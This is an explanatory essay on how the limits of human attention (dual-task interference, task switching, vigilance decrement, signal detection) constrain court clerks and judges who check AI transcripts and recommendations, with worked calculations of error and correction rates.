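# Human attention limits when overseeing AI systems in courtrooms and other high-workload settings

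## The work of checking AI output in a courtroom

Courts, hospitals and other busy workplaces use AI systems to transcribe speech, recommend decisions and draft documents. These systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a human-in-the-loop check, in which a person must examine the output before it takes effect. This reviewer has to find and correct errors, often while doing other work. The number of errors a reviewer can catch depends partly on the software and partly on the limits of human attention. Psychologists have studied these limits in laboratories for decades, while court administrators mostly deal with them as a staffing problem.

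In a hypothetical custody hearing without a stenographer, speech-recognition software displays a transcript on the clerk's screen a second or two after each person speaks. A witness testifies, "I did not see him near the house that night," and the software leaves out the word "not." The court expects the clerk to notice such mistakes, but she is writing a number on an exhibit, and by the time she looks up, the lawyer has asked two more questions. Government Technology's *More Than Stenography* reports that the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida tested a live speech-to-text product, and that its administrator wanted more editing tools before using it widely.

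### What the courtroom monitor already does

The fullest list of that clerk's other duties is in *Making the Record Utilizing Digital Electronic Recording* (Suskin, McMillan and Hall, 2013), from the National Center for State Courts, a research and consulting body for American state courts. The paper sets out the Center's procedures for the courtroom monitor, who runs the recording equipment, listens to the recording and keeps log notes.

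The monitor wears headphones throughout the hearing and listens to what the system has captured on its audio channels rather than to the voices in the room, because a witness can be audible from the clerk's desk while her microphone is off. While listening, the monitor types log notes that let a judge or transcriber find a passage later. For a trial, the notes cover the swearing of each witness, the start of each examination, every objection and ruling, each step in admitting an exhibit, the spelling of names and technical terms, and silent answers such as a nod. Suskin and colleagues suggest about fifty kinds of entry. If speakers move between microphones, the monitor also needs a private code to show who is talking on which channel.

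Many courts give the monitor further duties, which may include marking exhibits, administering oaths and looking after the evidence. Some courts also have the monitor enter appearances, orders and the next hearing date into the court's case management system. At an arraignment, these entries can include fine amounts and conditions of release. When the judge wants to hear earlier testimony, the monitor finds it and plays it back. Suskin and colleagues advise the monitor to ask everyone to wait after the playback until the monitor is ready to resume.

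The monitor must also decide when to interrupt. Mumbling, two people talking at once, rustling papers and a muted microphone can all justify stopping the hearing, but an interruption may do harm at a critical point in testimony. The monitor is supposed to agree with the judge beforehand on how to interrupt.

All of these duties concern recording. They do not include correcting AI text, which did not exist for courtrooms in 2013, when Suskin and colleagues judged that computers could not yet produce a live courtroom transcript at 95 per cent accuracy. Correction would therefore add to the monitor's duties, and it requires a different kind of listening. When checking a recording, the monitor listens for whether a transcriber could make out the words later. Checking a transcript means remembering the spoken words, reading the words on the screen, comparing the two and deciding whether the text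 is right. For example, a recording of "I did not see him" can be flawless even though the transcript omits the "not".

Some courts spread the monitor's attention across several rooms. The National Center for State Courts' *Recording of Court Proceedings* describes operators who monitor up to four courtrooms at once from a remote location, listening to the audio, watching sound-level indicators for each channel and writing log notes. This account, too, is about recording. The indicators can show that a microphone has gone dead in a room nobody is listening to at that moment, but they can't show that a word is wrong. Officials of the American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers told *Government Technology* that they prefer one reporter per case but would accept several cases at a time for low-stakes matters such as traffic tickets.

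Monitoring the recording in even one courtroom can be too much for a clerk with other duties. The Tennessee Administrative Office of the Courts' *Instructions for Digital Recording and Transcribing Court Proceedings* (2015) require staff to monitor by headset at all times while keeping a log of events. But a National Center study appended to the North Carolina Administrative Office of the Courts' *Report on Use and Compensation of Court Reporters in North Carolina* (2014) concluded that the state's Superior Court clerks could not monitor recordings effectively, because they were already impanelling juries, swearing in witnesses, labelling exhibits, entering judgments and keeping the minutes. In the District Courts, where clerks did run the recorders, some monitored carefully with a headset and log notes, while others just started the recorder in the morning and stopped it at the end of the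 session. Few if any were free to interrupt. One court reporter described a 100-page transcript with 147 inaudible passages.

That last figure is an anecdote from a focus group participant whose profession the recorders threatened. The conclusion about clerks deserves more weight. The study favoured adopting digital recording in North Carolina's Superior Courts, so there was no reason to exaggerate the labour involved, and it still advised the state to hire separate clerks to do the monitoring. However, it relied on interviews and focus groups and did not measure how many faults a busy clerk misses.

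### Three different jobs

"Human review" can mean at least three things in a court, and they make very different demands.

In the custody hearing, the clerk does live review, which means checking the transcript while people are still talking. This has a great advantage because the witness is still there and can repeat an answer. But a reviewer who stops to replay a sentence misses the next one, and the other duties on the monitor's list also take time away from checking.

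In after-the-fact review, the reviewer can pause the recording, replay a passage and, on a multi-channel system, isolate a single microphone. The North Carolina reporter with the 147 inaudible passages had listened to the hearing several times on different channels. This review takes time. Court reporters in that state estimated that they produced 10 to 15 pages of transcript an hour, including printing, proofing and binding, and correcting an AI draft may be quicker or slower depending on the draft's quality. A later reviewer also cannot recover words that no microphone picked up, yet anyone who transcribes a recording in California must declare under penalty of perjury that the transcript is full, true and correct (California Courts, 2025).

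A judge who reviews an AI system's recommendation or draft order has to compare it with the case file, the law and an independent view of the case, because no recording can settle whether it is correct. A mistake may lie in a fact, in a rule or in the weight given to either, and two competent judges may disagree about whether there is an error. The same judge may also have to check the transcript. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) quotes a judge who said, "I no longer have a clerk due to funding issues," and who described using AI tools both to transcribe hearings and to compare them with case law and statutes. If the transcript in such a chamber drops a "not", the legal analysis starts from the wrong testimony, and only the judge is in a position to notice.

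A result from one of these jobs is weak evidence about another. For example, a proofreader who uses headphones and can pause the recording may catch nearly every error, but we can't infer much from that about what a clerk will catch during cross-examination.

### How to count errors

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate: the number of words substituted, omitted or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. In symbols,

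WER = (S + O + I) / N

where S, O and I count the three kinds of mistake and N is the number of spoken words. The witness's sentence has ten words:

*I did not see him near the house that night.*

If the transcript of "I did not see him near the house that night" drops only the word "not", it has one omission in ten words and a word error rate of 10 per cent. If the program instead writes "I did see him near the the horse that night", it has omitted "not", inserted a second "the" and substituted "horse" for "house", so the rate is 30 per cent.

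The measure gives every word the same weight. A transcript that keeps the "not" but turns "the house" into "a house" also scores 10 per cent, though that error would matter to hardly anyone. A transcript with a ruinous mistake can therefore have a lower error rate than one whose errors are mostly trivial.

The reviewer's workload depends on how fast people talk as well as on the error rate. Texas requires trainee court reporters to reach 95 per cent accuracy at 225 words a minute for five minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried in June 2026. That allows 56 mistakes in 1,125 words. At the same speaking pace, a program with the same 5 per cent error rate would make about eleven errors a minute, or one every five or six seconds. At 150 words a minute, it would still make one every eight seconds.

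The basic measure of a reviewer's performance is the detection rate, the share of errors that he or she finds. If an hour of testimony contains 9,000 spoken words and the transcript has a 5 per cent word error rate, there are 450 errors. A reviewer who finds and fixes 270 of them has a detection rate of 60 per cent and leaves 180 errors, or 2 per cent of the words spoken.

Detection rate alone is easy to inflate, since a reviewer who marked every word as suspect would score 100 per cent. Hence the need to count false alarms as well: correct output that the reviewer marks as wrong. In after-the-fact review a false alarm usually costs only the time it takes to replay the passage. In live review it may mean stopping a witness for nothing, or changing a correct word from a faulty memory of what the witness said. If the reviewer in the example also spoils 45 correct words, the transcript ends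 with 225 errors and a rate of 2.5 per cent. More generally, if *w* is the original word error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the number of newly spoiled words per word spoken, the rate after review is

*w*(1 − *d*) + *f*

provided that the reviewer repairs correctly whatever he or she finds. A careless review can thus leave a good transcript worse than it was. With *w* at 1 per cent, a reviewer who catches half the errors and spoils one word in a hundred raises the rate to 1.5 per cent.

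Researchers who study automation also divide the reviewer's failures into two types. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system raised no alert. For example, many transcription programs highlight low-confidence words, and a clerk who checks only those may miss a dropped "not". An error of commission is following the system's wrong advice, as when a clerk who heard "house" correctly accepts the program's suggestion of "horse", or a judge adopts a recommendation that the evidence in the file contradicts. The two types need different remedies, because more alerts might reduce errors of omission but would not help a reviewer who trusts the alerts too much.

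### Why courts turn to these tools

The main pressure is a shortage of court reporters. Their number in the United States fell by 21 per cent over a decade, to fewer than 23,000, according to an industry estimate that Mint cited. North Dakota phased out stenographers in 2026 and now records all proceedings. Its court administrator cited both the shortage and the cost, since a party might pay hundreds of dollars for a stenographer's transcript but $10 for an electronic recording.

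California took longer to allow electronic recording. A state statute barred it in most civil cases, including family and probate matters, even when no reporter was available. The Los Angeles County Superior Court alone held more than 332,000 hearings without a verbatim record in 2023. On 10 August 2026, the state's Supreme Court made an exception in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that trial courts must give litigants who cannot afford a private reporter some way to get an official verbatim record, including by electronic recording.

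Guerrero called the causes of the shortfall "complex and disputed". In a statement reported by Davis Vanguard (2026), the Los Angeles County Court Reporters Association accuses the courts of spreading a false narrative of scarcity and points out that new licences rose from 37 in 2021 to 359 in 2025. But a few hundred new licences a year is still few compared with the number of hearings that went unrecorded, and nearly half of California's active licences are at least thirty years old, so many of their holders must be near retirement.

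The California decision is about audio recording and does not authorise AI transcripts, but it does create a need for transcription. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) points out that a litigant with a recording still lacks a transcript, and that the court has not yet decided when a poor litigant can get one for free. Cheap automatic transcription is an obvious way to produce these transcripts, but someone would have to check them.

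Workload adds to the pressure, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center surveyed 116 judges and court staff for their 2026 report. Half said caseloads had risen over the previous two years, while 10 per cent said they had fallen, and more than half said the issues had become more complex. But the National Center's own data show that caseloads nationally fell by 27 per cent between 2012 and 2024 and remain below their pre-pandemic level. The sample is small, the answers are impressions, and Thomson Reuters sells software to courts, so the survey is better evidence of how stretched court staff feel than of how much work there is.

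Courts are still at an early stage of adopting AI. Just over 10 per cent of respondents said that their court had built AI tools into its operations, while more than 70 per cent said that their court had not and did not plan to within a year. Only 11 per cent had AI training that their court required for their role. Staff shortages are a bigger problem for anyone designing a review step. In the past year, 59 per cent of respondents had experienced shortages, and 72 per cent of those expected to remain short of clerks, the staff a court would most naturally ask to check AI output.

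## What happens when people do two tasks at once

Suppose the witness in the custody hearing finishes a sentence just as the judge asks the clerk for the next exhibit. The clerk has to decide both whether the words on the screen match what she heard and which exhibit to hand over. Psychologists have studied simpler versions of this situation since the 1930s and have found that people struggle to make two decisions at once, even when both are very easy.

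### The refractory period experiment

In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and presses one of two buttons depending on its pitch. Shortly after the tone starts, some digits appear on a screen, and the participant says the highest one aloud. The participant tries to respond to both signals as fast as possible, usually giving priority to the tone. The experimenter varies the interval between the signals from about 50 milliseconds to a second and measures the time from each signal to its response.

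People usually respond to the tone in about the same time whatever the interval. Their response to the digits slows as the interval shrinks, often by nearly one millisecond for every millisecond cut from the interval. Telford reported a slowing of this kind in 1931 and called it the psychological refractory period, after the brief time in which a neuron that has just fired will not readily fire again.

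In *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994), a review of six decades of experiments, Pashler reported that almost every pair of tasks tested produces the delay. It occurs even when one response is spoken and the other is a button press, when one response uses a hand and the other a foot, or when one signal is a sound and the other a picture. So the need to use the same hand or the same sense for both tasks can't fully explain the delay.

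People answer the second signal late because they have to respond to the first, not because the second surprises them. In one experiment that Pashler describes, Bertelson kept the interval between the signals constant for a whole block of trials, so participants knew exactly when the second signal would come, but the delay was only slightly smaller. When participants could ignore the first signal, they answered the second almost as fast as usual.

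### The central bottleneck

The leading explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the signal, selecting a response and executing it. Under the central bottleneck hypothesis, which Welford championed in the 1950s, the mind selects responses for only one task at a time. Perception and execution can overlap with any stage of the other task, but response selection for the second task has to wait until response selection for the first is finished. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, a more recent paper, uses the same three stages.

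This gives a formula for the second reaction time. The mind finishes selecting the first response A1 + B1 after the first signal. If the second signal comes *s* milliseconds after the first, then, counting from the second signal, the selection mechanism becomes free after A1 + B1 − *s*. The mind also can't select a response to the second signal before perceiving it, which takes A2. Selection therefore starts at whichever of these two moments is later:

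RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − *s*, A2) + B2 + C2

Suppose that in each task perception takes 100 ms and selecting a response takes 150 ms, and that executing the second response takes 80 ms. If the second signal comes 50 ms after the first, the selection mechanism becomes free 200 ms after the second signal, so the second response takes 200 + 150 + 80 = 430 ms. If the interval is 150 ms, the mechanism becomes free just as perception of the second signal ends, and the response takes 100 + 150 + 80 = 330 ms. Longer intervals also give 330 ms, because the second task doesn't have to wait for the mechanism. Below 150 ms, shortening the interval by 1 ms lengthens the response time by 1 ms.

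Many theories could explain why the second response slows down. The formula is useful because it also predicts what happens when an experimenter lengthens a particular stage.

If response selection is the bottleneck, the time taken to carry out the first response (C1) should not delay the second. Pashler and Christian tested this by having participants respond to the first signal with either one keypress or three. Three keypresses took 489 ms longer to complete than one but delayed the spoken second response by only 64 ms. Pashler suggests this delay arose because participants occasionally had to correct the sequence, which would occupy the selection mechanism again.

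If the second signal is faint and takes 40 ms longer to perceive, the response should come 40 ms later at a long interval. At a 50 ms interval, the faintness should add no delay, because perception takes 140 ms and the selection mechanism is busy until 200 ms. Experiments have confirmed that the delay from dimness shrinks at short intervals. Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller, where a customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly while queuing loses no time.

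Making the second selection harder should instead add the same delay at every interval. McCann and Johnston asked participants to press a key according to the size of a shape. The second response was about 60 ms slower when sizes were matched to keys arbitrarily instead of in order, at both short and long intervals. If participants had been able to select the second response while still selecting the first, the slowdown would have been smaller at short intervals.

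Recalling something from memory seems to need the same mechanism. In Carrier and Pashler's experiment, the second task was to recall word pairs that participants had memorised earlier. Participants took longer to recall the pairs they had studied less, by the same amount at every interval between the two tasks. This matters for the clerk because she has to recall what the witness said to check a sentence.

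Doing two tasks at once interferes much less with perception. In another of Pashler's experiments, participants pressed a button in response to a tone while looking for a green T in a brief display of green Os and red Ts. They found the T almost as accurately when the tasks overlapped as when they did not. In other studies, however, judging which of two nearly equal boxes was wider, or mentally rotating a letter to see whether it was a mirror image, had to wait for the first task. Pashler concludes that the bottleneck may often limit forming, manipulating or comparing images.

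None of these participants compared a spoken sentence with a written one, but that task seems more like judging two nearly equal boxes than spotting a green T. If so, a clerk who is working out which exhibit the judge wants may recognise every word in the new line of text but be unable to judge whether the line is right until she has identified the exhibit.

### Sharing, scheduling and practice

In one rival theory, people divide a limited mental capacity between tasks. Kahneman and McLeod applied this idea to the refractory period in the 1970s, and Tombu and Jolicœur published a model of central capacity sharing in 2003.

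The two theories are hard to tell apart. Suppose the durations are as above, the signals are 50 ms apart, and two selections running together each go at half speed. The first selection starts 100 ms after the first signal and runs alone for 50 ms. Both then run at half speed until 350 ms, when the first one finishes. The second needs another 50 ms at full speed and finishes at 400 ms. Under a strict bottleneck, the second selection starts at 250 ms and also finishes at 400 ms, so both theories predict a second reaction time of 430 ms. The predictions differ only for the first response, which comes 100 ms later with sharing.

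In most experiments the first response slows little, which supports the bottleneck theory. But experimenters usually tell participants to put the first task first, so participants who could share their capacity between tasks might still give it all to the first. Pashler therefore asked participants to treat the tasks equally. Most still finished one task and then the other, while the rest delayed their first response and gave both together. He found no sign of sharing, though he accepted that a single study could not rule it out. Even if a busy clerk could share her capacity, she would have no more of it, and she would be slower with the exhibit as well as with the transcript.

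A more optimistic theory says that people can select two responses at once but often choose not to. Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance*, introduced a framework for simulating how people do several tasks, in which a simulated person can apply separate sets of if-then rules to different tasks simultaneously. In the simulations, the refractory delay arises because the simulated person schedules the tasks to follow the experimenter's instructions about which comes first.

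The simulations fit the reaction times from the standard experiment well, but so do simulations with a bottleneck. Byrne and Anderson (2001) built a model in which people think one step at a time but can see, hear and move while they think. It reproduced even subtle results that Meyer and Kieras had explained with their own model. To distinguish between the theories, researchers needed an experiment that strongly encouraged people to overlap their decisions.

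Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, tried to create those conditions. Their participants heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". At the same moment, they saw a circle in one of three positions and pressed the matching key. The researchers told them to treat the tasks equally and paid them for speed and accuracy. After dropping one person who made too many errors, the team analysed results from seven people.

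In the first session that combined the tasks, participants took 725 ms to respond to the tone, compared with 604 ms when they did only that task. Three sessions later, they took 456 ms with both tasks and 445 ms with one. The slowdown in the keypress from doing both tasks fell from 46 ms to 4 ms. By then, each participant had done each task about 2,000 times.

Neither of the remaining gaps was statistically significant, but the experiment was small. The 11 ms gap for the tone had a standard error of 10 ms, so the data are compatible with a true delay of up to 35 ms. Even that would be far less than the 100 ms or more that Schumacher and colleagues expected from a bottleneck.

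A defender of the bottleneck can also point out that the keypress was very easy, so participants may have selected the key before they finished identifying the tone. In the formula, A1 + B1 for the keypress would then be smaller than A2 for the tone, and the response to the tone could be selected without waiting.

Schumacher and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a third experiment with an awkward pairing of positions and keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. Of eleven new participants, five showed almost no interference by the end, averaging 451 ms when they did both tasks and 437 ms on trials in the same block that required only one. Four others were still about 170 ms slower when they did both, and the remaining two fell in between. The researchers attribute the difference to daring and cautious ways of scheduling the tasks.

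Tombu (2003), in *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing*, argued that confounding effects may have hidden the interference in such studies. In two experiments that reduced these effects, he found statistically significant interference. The abstract of his talk doesn't give the size of the interference, so it may have been small. Even so, his result gives reason to doubt that practice removes the limit completely.

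*Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* still presents a structural bottleneck and a strategic choice to work serially as competing explanations for the delay. According to *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, hundreds of studies have traced the delay to response selection without explaining why that stage is so easily overloaded. Without that explanation, nobody can deduce from the theory whether a complicated job such as correcting testimony is subject to the same limit.

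In their second experiment, Schumacher and colleagues told the practised participants from the first to answer the tone before the circle. The delay came back, and participants made errors on 12 per cent of keypresses at the shortest interval, compared with 2.6 per cent at the longest. Courts can learn from this result before psychologists settle their disagreement, because clerks face the same kind of instruction. When a judge asks for an exhibit, the clerk has to deal with it before the transcript, even if the clerk could in principle do both at once.

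The practice in these experiments was also unusually favourable, because participants repeated a handful of fixed responses thousands of times. Some of a courtroom monitor's duties are a little like that. After a year of typing the same abbreviation for a sustained objection, the monitor probably does it quickly and with little thought. Checking testimony is much less repetitive, because nearly every sentence is new. Simultaneous interpreters and live captioners seem to process new sentences while producing earlier ones, but they are specialists who train to do both at once.

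### Listening while reading

The refractory period experiments mostly use different kinds of signals deliberately, such as a tone and a digit, but a clerk checking a live transcript has to handle two streams of language.

Multiple-resource theory deals with this kind of overlap. It holds that people have several separate pools of mental capacity, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, distinguishes tasks along four dimensions:

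- whether they involve perceiving and thinking or selecting and carrying out actions
- whether the material is verbal or spatial
- whether it arrives through the ears or the eyes
- if it arrives through the eyes, whether it needs sharp central vision, as reading does, or the wider field of vision that helps people to walk or stay in a lane

Listening and reading use different senses, which makes them easier to do together, but both involve perception and words. Wickens says such tasks "may also compete" for verbal resources. The theory implies that listening while reading is harder than listening while watching something non-verbal, but it does not show that people cannot do both.

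Wickens also describes a simple way to score the interference. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap, for a maximum of 8. If listening to testimony is easy and checking a transcript is difficult, the pair scores 3 for difficulty and 2 for overlap, a total of 5. Listening while glancing at a sound-level bar scores about 3, because both tasks are easy and they overlap only in being perceptual. Checking the transcript while reading the label on an exhibit scores 7, because the tasks overlap on every dimension.

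These scores depend on judgements about how hard each task is, and Wickens warns that the model predicts relative differences between conditions. It can't predict whether a clerk who scores 5 will catch 80 per cent of errors or 20 per cent. It does suggest that the monitor's existing tasks, listening to the testimony and checking the levels by eye, are easier to combine than the tasks a live transcript would add.

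The scoring also leaves out a difficulty specific to checking. Because the text lags behind the speech, the clerk reads one sentence while hearing the next, and both are about the same events in similar words. Hirst and Kalmar, whose work both Pashler and Wickens discuss, had people monitor a different sequence in each ear. The participants did much worse when both sequences called for the same kind of check, such as two number series, than when one was a number series and the other a spelling. Pashler suspects that similar items interfered with each other in short-term memory. If he is right, a live transcript is hard to check because the clerk has to keep "I did not see him near the house" in mind while the witness says something else about the same house.

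### The cost of switching

A clerk who can't do two things at once can alternate, but switching takes extra time. In 1927, Jersild asked people to alternate between two simple tasks with numbers. In Pashler's example, a person reads one number aloud, then adds six to the next number and says the sum. People who alternated took hundreds of milliseconds longer per item than people who repeated the same task.

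Pashler thinks switching tasks slows people down when the same kind of signal requires different responses in the two tasks. If one task always involves tones and the other always involves letters, people can keep both sets of instructions ready. In Jersild's tasks, a number could require either response, so people had to prepare again each time they switched.

Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the central bottleneck*, found evidence of similar processes in a dual-task experiment. Besides the bottleneck, they identified one process that sets up the plan for a task and another that suppresses the first task's plan so that the second task can begin.

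The courtroom monitor often faces a situation Jersild studied, in which the same input can call for either of two tasks. If a lawyer says, "Objection, hearsay," the monitor has to write a log note and also check that the software has not written "here say". A judge's request to hand over an exhibit is less likely to cause this confusion, because it sounds nothing like testimony.

The switching delays measured in the laboratory are short, but they can add up during a hearing. If each switch took half a second, and the clerk switched to the transcript and back for eight errors a minute, she would lose eight seconds of that minute. She would probably lose more in practice, because Jersild's participants had nothing to find and little to remember, while she has to find her place on the screen and remember what the witness said.

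### From milliseconds to minutes

The bottleneck matters in court because a real correction contains many decisions, which together may occupy the clerk for several seconds. A refractory delay of 100 ms on each of eight errors a minute would go unnoticed, since it adds up to less than a second.

Some evidence suggests that the same limit applies in longer tasks. Craik argued in the 1940s that tasks that look continuous, such as tracking a moving target, are made up of separate decisions. Pashler and Johnston later tested whether repeating a task would make it automatic, so that people could respond to a second signal immediately. The repeated task delayed the second response at least as much as a single trial did. In informal studies, Whipple and Pashler found that silently counting down by sevens interfered strongly with choosing responses, which suggests that private thought uses some of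 the same mental processes.

Despite the bottleneck, people can do two long tasks well at the same time if each needs a decision only now and then, because they can fit the decisions for one into the gaps left by the other. Pashler thinks this may be how people drive while thinking about something else. They watch for pedestrians, which is largely perception, and drop the other thought when a pedestrian steps out. This works as long as that thought can be postponed.

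A clerk also gets pauses, when lawyers shuffle papers, judges read documents or witnesses hesitate. But few courtroom tasks can wait for long. The next question comes whether or not she has finished with the last answer, and her memory of that answer fades.

Driving studies give some idea of how people behave when neither task can wait. Wickens reports on drivers in a simulator who followed roads of varying difficulty while doing a second task that they heard, saw straight ahead or had to look down to see. A version of his scoring method accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92 per cent in how well they did the second task. These percentages are less impressive than they sound because there were only nine combinations of road and display. The method also failed to predict how well drivers stayed in their lane, partly because they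 prioritised lane-keeping at the expense of everything else.

Clerks probably also protect some duties at the expense of others. A missing exhibit stops the hearing and everyone sees whose fault it is, but a wrong word in the transcript may go unnoticed for months. A clerk under pressure therefore has good reason to cut back on checking the transcript first.

### How much time live correction takes

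People can do two tasks at once only if there is enough time for both. For live correction, we can estimate the time needed from the speed of speech, the word error rate and how many seconds each correction takes.

If people speak at 160 words a minute and the software has a word error rate of 5 per cent, it makes 8 errors a minute. If the clerk notices all of them and needs 6 seconds per error to recall the right word, find the place, type the change and look back at the newest line, corrections take 48 seconds of every minute. That leaves 12 seconds for exhibits, log notes and everything else.

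If each correction takes 10 seconds, the clerk has 80 seconds of work to do every minute, so the backlog grows by 20 seconds a minute. After half an hour of continuous speech, she still has 60 errors to fix, which is 10 minutes of work. To keep up, she would have to fix each error within 7.5 seconds if she had no other duties, or within 5 seconds if other duties took 20 seconds of each minute.

The 6- and 10-second correction times are assumptions, not courtroom measurements. A good editing tool might shorten them, while an unfamiliar surname could take far longer than 10 seconds. Speaking speed also varies. At the pace of the Texas reporters' test, the same error rate would make even 6-second corrections take more than a minute for each minute of speech.

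Averages make the job look easier than it is, because errors don't arrive at even intervals. A mumbled answer may contain four, followed by half a minute of perfect text. If errors arrive at random, at an average of 8 a minute, and each takes exactly 6 seconds to handle, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 12 seconds before the clerk can start on an error, even if she has no other task. By then the speakers have said another 32 words, and she has had to remember the original sentence while they talked.

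The clerk is also likely to miss new errors while she fixes old ones. During a 6-second correction, the witness says 16 words. If corrections take 48 seconds of a minute, the witness says 128 of that minute's 160 words while the clerk is fixing something. She may hear them, as the experiments on perception suggest, but she has little chance to compare them with the text. In practice, the clerk would give up on some errors and never notice others, so her detection rate would fall and the backlog would not grow forever.

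She could save time by correcting only the errors that matter. If two of the eight errors in a minute change the meaning, and she can dismiss each of the other six in a second, the work falls from 48 seconds to 18. But she has to judge correctly, under time pressure, which errors matter. A missing "not" is easy to overlook because the word is only three letters long and the sentence can still be grammatical without it.

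Corrections don't queue up during review after the fact, because the reviewer can pause the recording. If half an hour of speech has 240 errors and each takes 10 seconds to fix, correcting them takes 40 minutes, plus the time spent listening and reading.

Better software makes the biggest difference to live correction. The table shows how many seconds of correction each minute of speech needs at 160 words a minute, assuming the clerk notices every error.

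| Word error rate | Errors per minute | Correction time at 6 seconds each | Correction time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 96 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 5% | 8 | 48 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 2% | 3.2 | 19 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1.6 | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 0.5% | 0.8 | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |

At 10 per cent, live correction is impossible under either assumption. At 2 per cent, the monitor could make corrections during a quiet hearing, but in a busy one this would still compete with their other duties. If one person covered four rooms with people speaking in all of them, the load at 2 per cent would be the same as at 8 per cent in a single room.

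At an error rate of 1 per cent or below, the clerk has plenty of time to fix the errors they find, but still has to check the same amount of text. An hour of continuous speech contains 9,600 words, so a rate of 0.5 per cent means 48 errors. Fixing them all at 6 seconds each would take less than five minutes, but the clerk would have to read about 200 words for every error, and people who watch for rare faults tend to miss more of them as time goes on.

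## Experiments on watching for rare failures

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. His experiments started a field that has more than 75 years of results on how people watch for rare events. A clerk who checks a nearly perfect transcript is also watching for something rare.

### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the simple device Mackworth used to reproduce the radar operator's task. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

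Participants missed far more skips after the first half-hour, and the detection rate stayed low for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Participants who took a break recovered completely.

The vigilance decrement, the drop in detection over time on a watch, varies in size. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reports results from three laboratories in which a signal came about every two minutes. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to just above 50. Even at the start, then, observers missed roughly 15 to 30 per cent of signals.

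Mackworth also had one group listen for a telephone while watching the clock. They did worse overall, although the telephone rang only once in two hours. After the caller urged them to try harder, their detection rate rose sharply. Another group watched a display of an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference.

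The telephone result is a bad sign for a clerk who must always be ready for a request from the judge. But it comes from one old experiment, and the call may have helped through its message or just by breaking the monotony.

A court can't use these curves to find an ideal shift length either. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the usual pattern, a steep early drop followed by a slower one, is a group average that individuals rarely follow closely.

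### Overload and boredom

Psychologists disagree about why watching gets harder. Under the resource-depletion theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replenish it. Under the underload theory, watching is too dull to hold people's attention, so they start responding mindlessly or thinking about something else.

There is evidence for and against the depletion theory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which more demanding tasks produced a steeper decline, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports significant declines when people had to hold both words and locations in memory, compared with only one of the two, as the depletion theory predicts. But in other experiments, people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had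 two tasks, reported more wandering thoughts as time passed, and did better when the experimenter made the task more varied.

The disagreement affects how the court should design the clerk's job. The court should take away her other duties if watching exhausts her, but a few other duties might keep her alert if watching bores her.

People may perform best at a moderate workload. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, detection declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, though a later study did not replicate this. Another proposal is that people's mental resources stay constant, but they gradually lose control over how they use them, so their attention drifts towards daydreams. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports a test of this idea in which vigilance and executive control declined together. But the correlation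 between them was fairly small, and at least one other study found no decline in control.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, September 2026) still lists the cause among the field's central problems. In courts, the answer probably depends on the reviewer's job. Boredom is unlikely to affect someone monitoring a busy trial, but it is a more plausible danger for someone who spends an afternoon alone with a recording and an almost flawless transcript. Breaks make sense under either theory, and the evidence for them goes back to Mackworth.

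### Ability and willingness

A reviewer can miss an error because she can't tell it from correct text, or because she suspects an error but doesn't act. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to watching tasks in the early 1960s, separates these two causes.

Suppose each line of a transcript makes the clerk suspicious to some degree, which we can score as a number. Correct lines score 0 on average, but some score higher because she half-hears a word or the witness talks oddly. Lines with an error score 2 on average. Scores for both kinds of line follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some correct lines seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The clerk has to choose a threshold and mark every line that scores above it.

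If her threshold is 1, she catches 84 per cent of the errors, because 84 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its average. She also wrongly marks 16 per cent of the correct lines. If she raises the threshold to 2, her detection rate falls to 50 per cent and her false alarm rate falls to 2 per cent.

She is equally good at telling correct lines from incorrect ones in both cases, because the distance between the two averages, which psychologists call sensitivity or *d′*, is still 2. Only her willingness to mark a line has changed. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object to the common practice of measuring vigilance by detections alone, since a change in either sensitivity or willingness can make detections fall.

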